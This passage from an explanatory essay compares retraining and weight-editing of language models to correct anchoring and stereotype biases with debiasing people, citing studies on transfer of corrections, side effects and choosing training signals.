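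Further training can change how a bias works inside the model. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the internal connections that carry an anchor's influence in small Qwen and Llama models, before and after instruction tuning. To test a set of connections, they ran the model on a question without the anchor, kept the activity in those connections, and replaced all other activity with that from a run with the anchor. A set scored 1 if this fully restored the model's preference for the right answer over the anchor, and 0 if it restored none.

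Owusu and colleagues found that the 5 percent of connections that mattered most for low anchors in the pretrained Qwen model scored 0.92 in that model. The top 5 percent from the instruction-tuned version scored only 0.29 in the pretrained model, even though the two sets shared about 65 percent of their connections. The connections for high anchors often transferred much better. A developer who corrects anchoring by altering particular connections should therefore retest the correction after each round of training.

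A correction trained on one model can sometimes be copied to a related model, which a teacher can't do with what a student has learned. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, studied social stereotypes rather than reasoning biases, but their method also changes weights. They trained a correction on pretrained models and added the same weight changes to the instruction-tuned versions, where it still reduced stereotyping.

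Editing weights can also have side effects. Liu and colleagues also tested an earlier weight-editing method on Llama 3. The original model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype 67.7 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be neutral. The edit overcorrected this to 45.2 percent, and the model also lost 26 of 94 points on a test of whether it prefers sensible sentences to irrelevant ones. Their own method, which reverses the training data whenever the preference falls below 50 percent, brought the preference to 51.7 percent and lowered the test score by 0.4 points.

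When a course in judgment overcorrects, some students may resist or forget it, but every copy of an overcorrected model makes the same new error. However, a developer who has kept the old weights can undo the change completely.

Retraining can also take little computing time per user, because one run serves everyone who later uses the model. Horter and colleagues estimate that a full run of their method takes about 36 hours on two graphics processors, while the debiasing games took each player about an hour. But Horter and colleagues used small models, and retraining a leading model would take far more computation. Retraining also requires access to the weights, which customers of closed models don't have.

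### Finding the right training signal

Developers can retrain a model, which avoids many of the limits of training people. But they still have to decide what the model should learn, so the human research remains relevant.

For some biases, the unbiased answer is fairly easy to find. A program can calculate the answer that Bayes' rule requires, and a developer can delete a random anchor to see how the model answers without it. This is much harder when the model should sometimes take a cue into account, such as a user's suggestion. Consistency training made models ignore suggestions whether they were right or wrong, and the ability to edit weights did not prevent this. In the experiment by Horter and colleagues, retraining barely helped where the judge could not recognise the bias.

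Developers also have to decide whether a bias needs correcting. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that balancing a dataset can help with social bias, but that developers must choose how to fix a cognitive bias, because mental shortcuts often work well. It suggests basing that decision on how well each bias works in the real world. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a related risk of paternalism when a language model overrules people's stated preferences. On the Linda problem, for example, their method could discount a rater who reasonably took "probable" to mean "plausible", the reading that Gigerenzer defends.

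Some human research therefore remains useful even though models can be retrained. Findings about how quickly people forget a lesson barely apply to fixed weights. But developers who train models on human ratings still need to know which errors raters tend to make and when an apparent error is reasonable. Horter and colleagues relied on this knowledge, since a psychologist helped develop the smaller of their two sets of problems.
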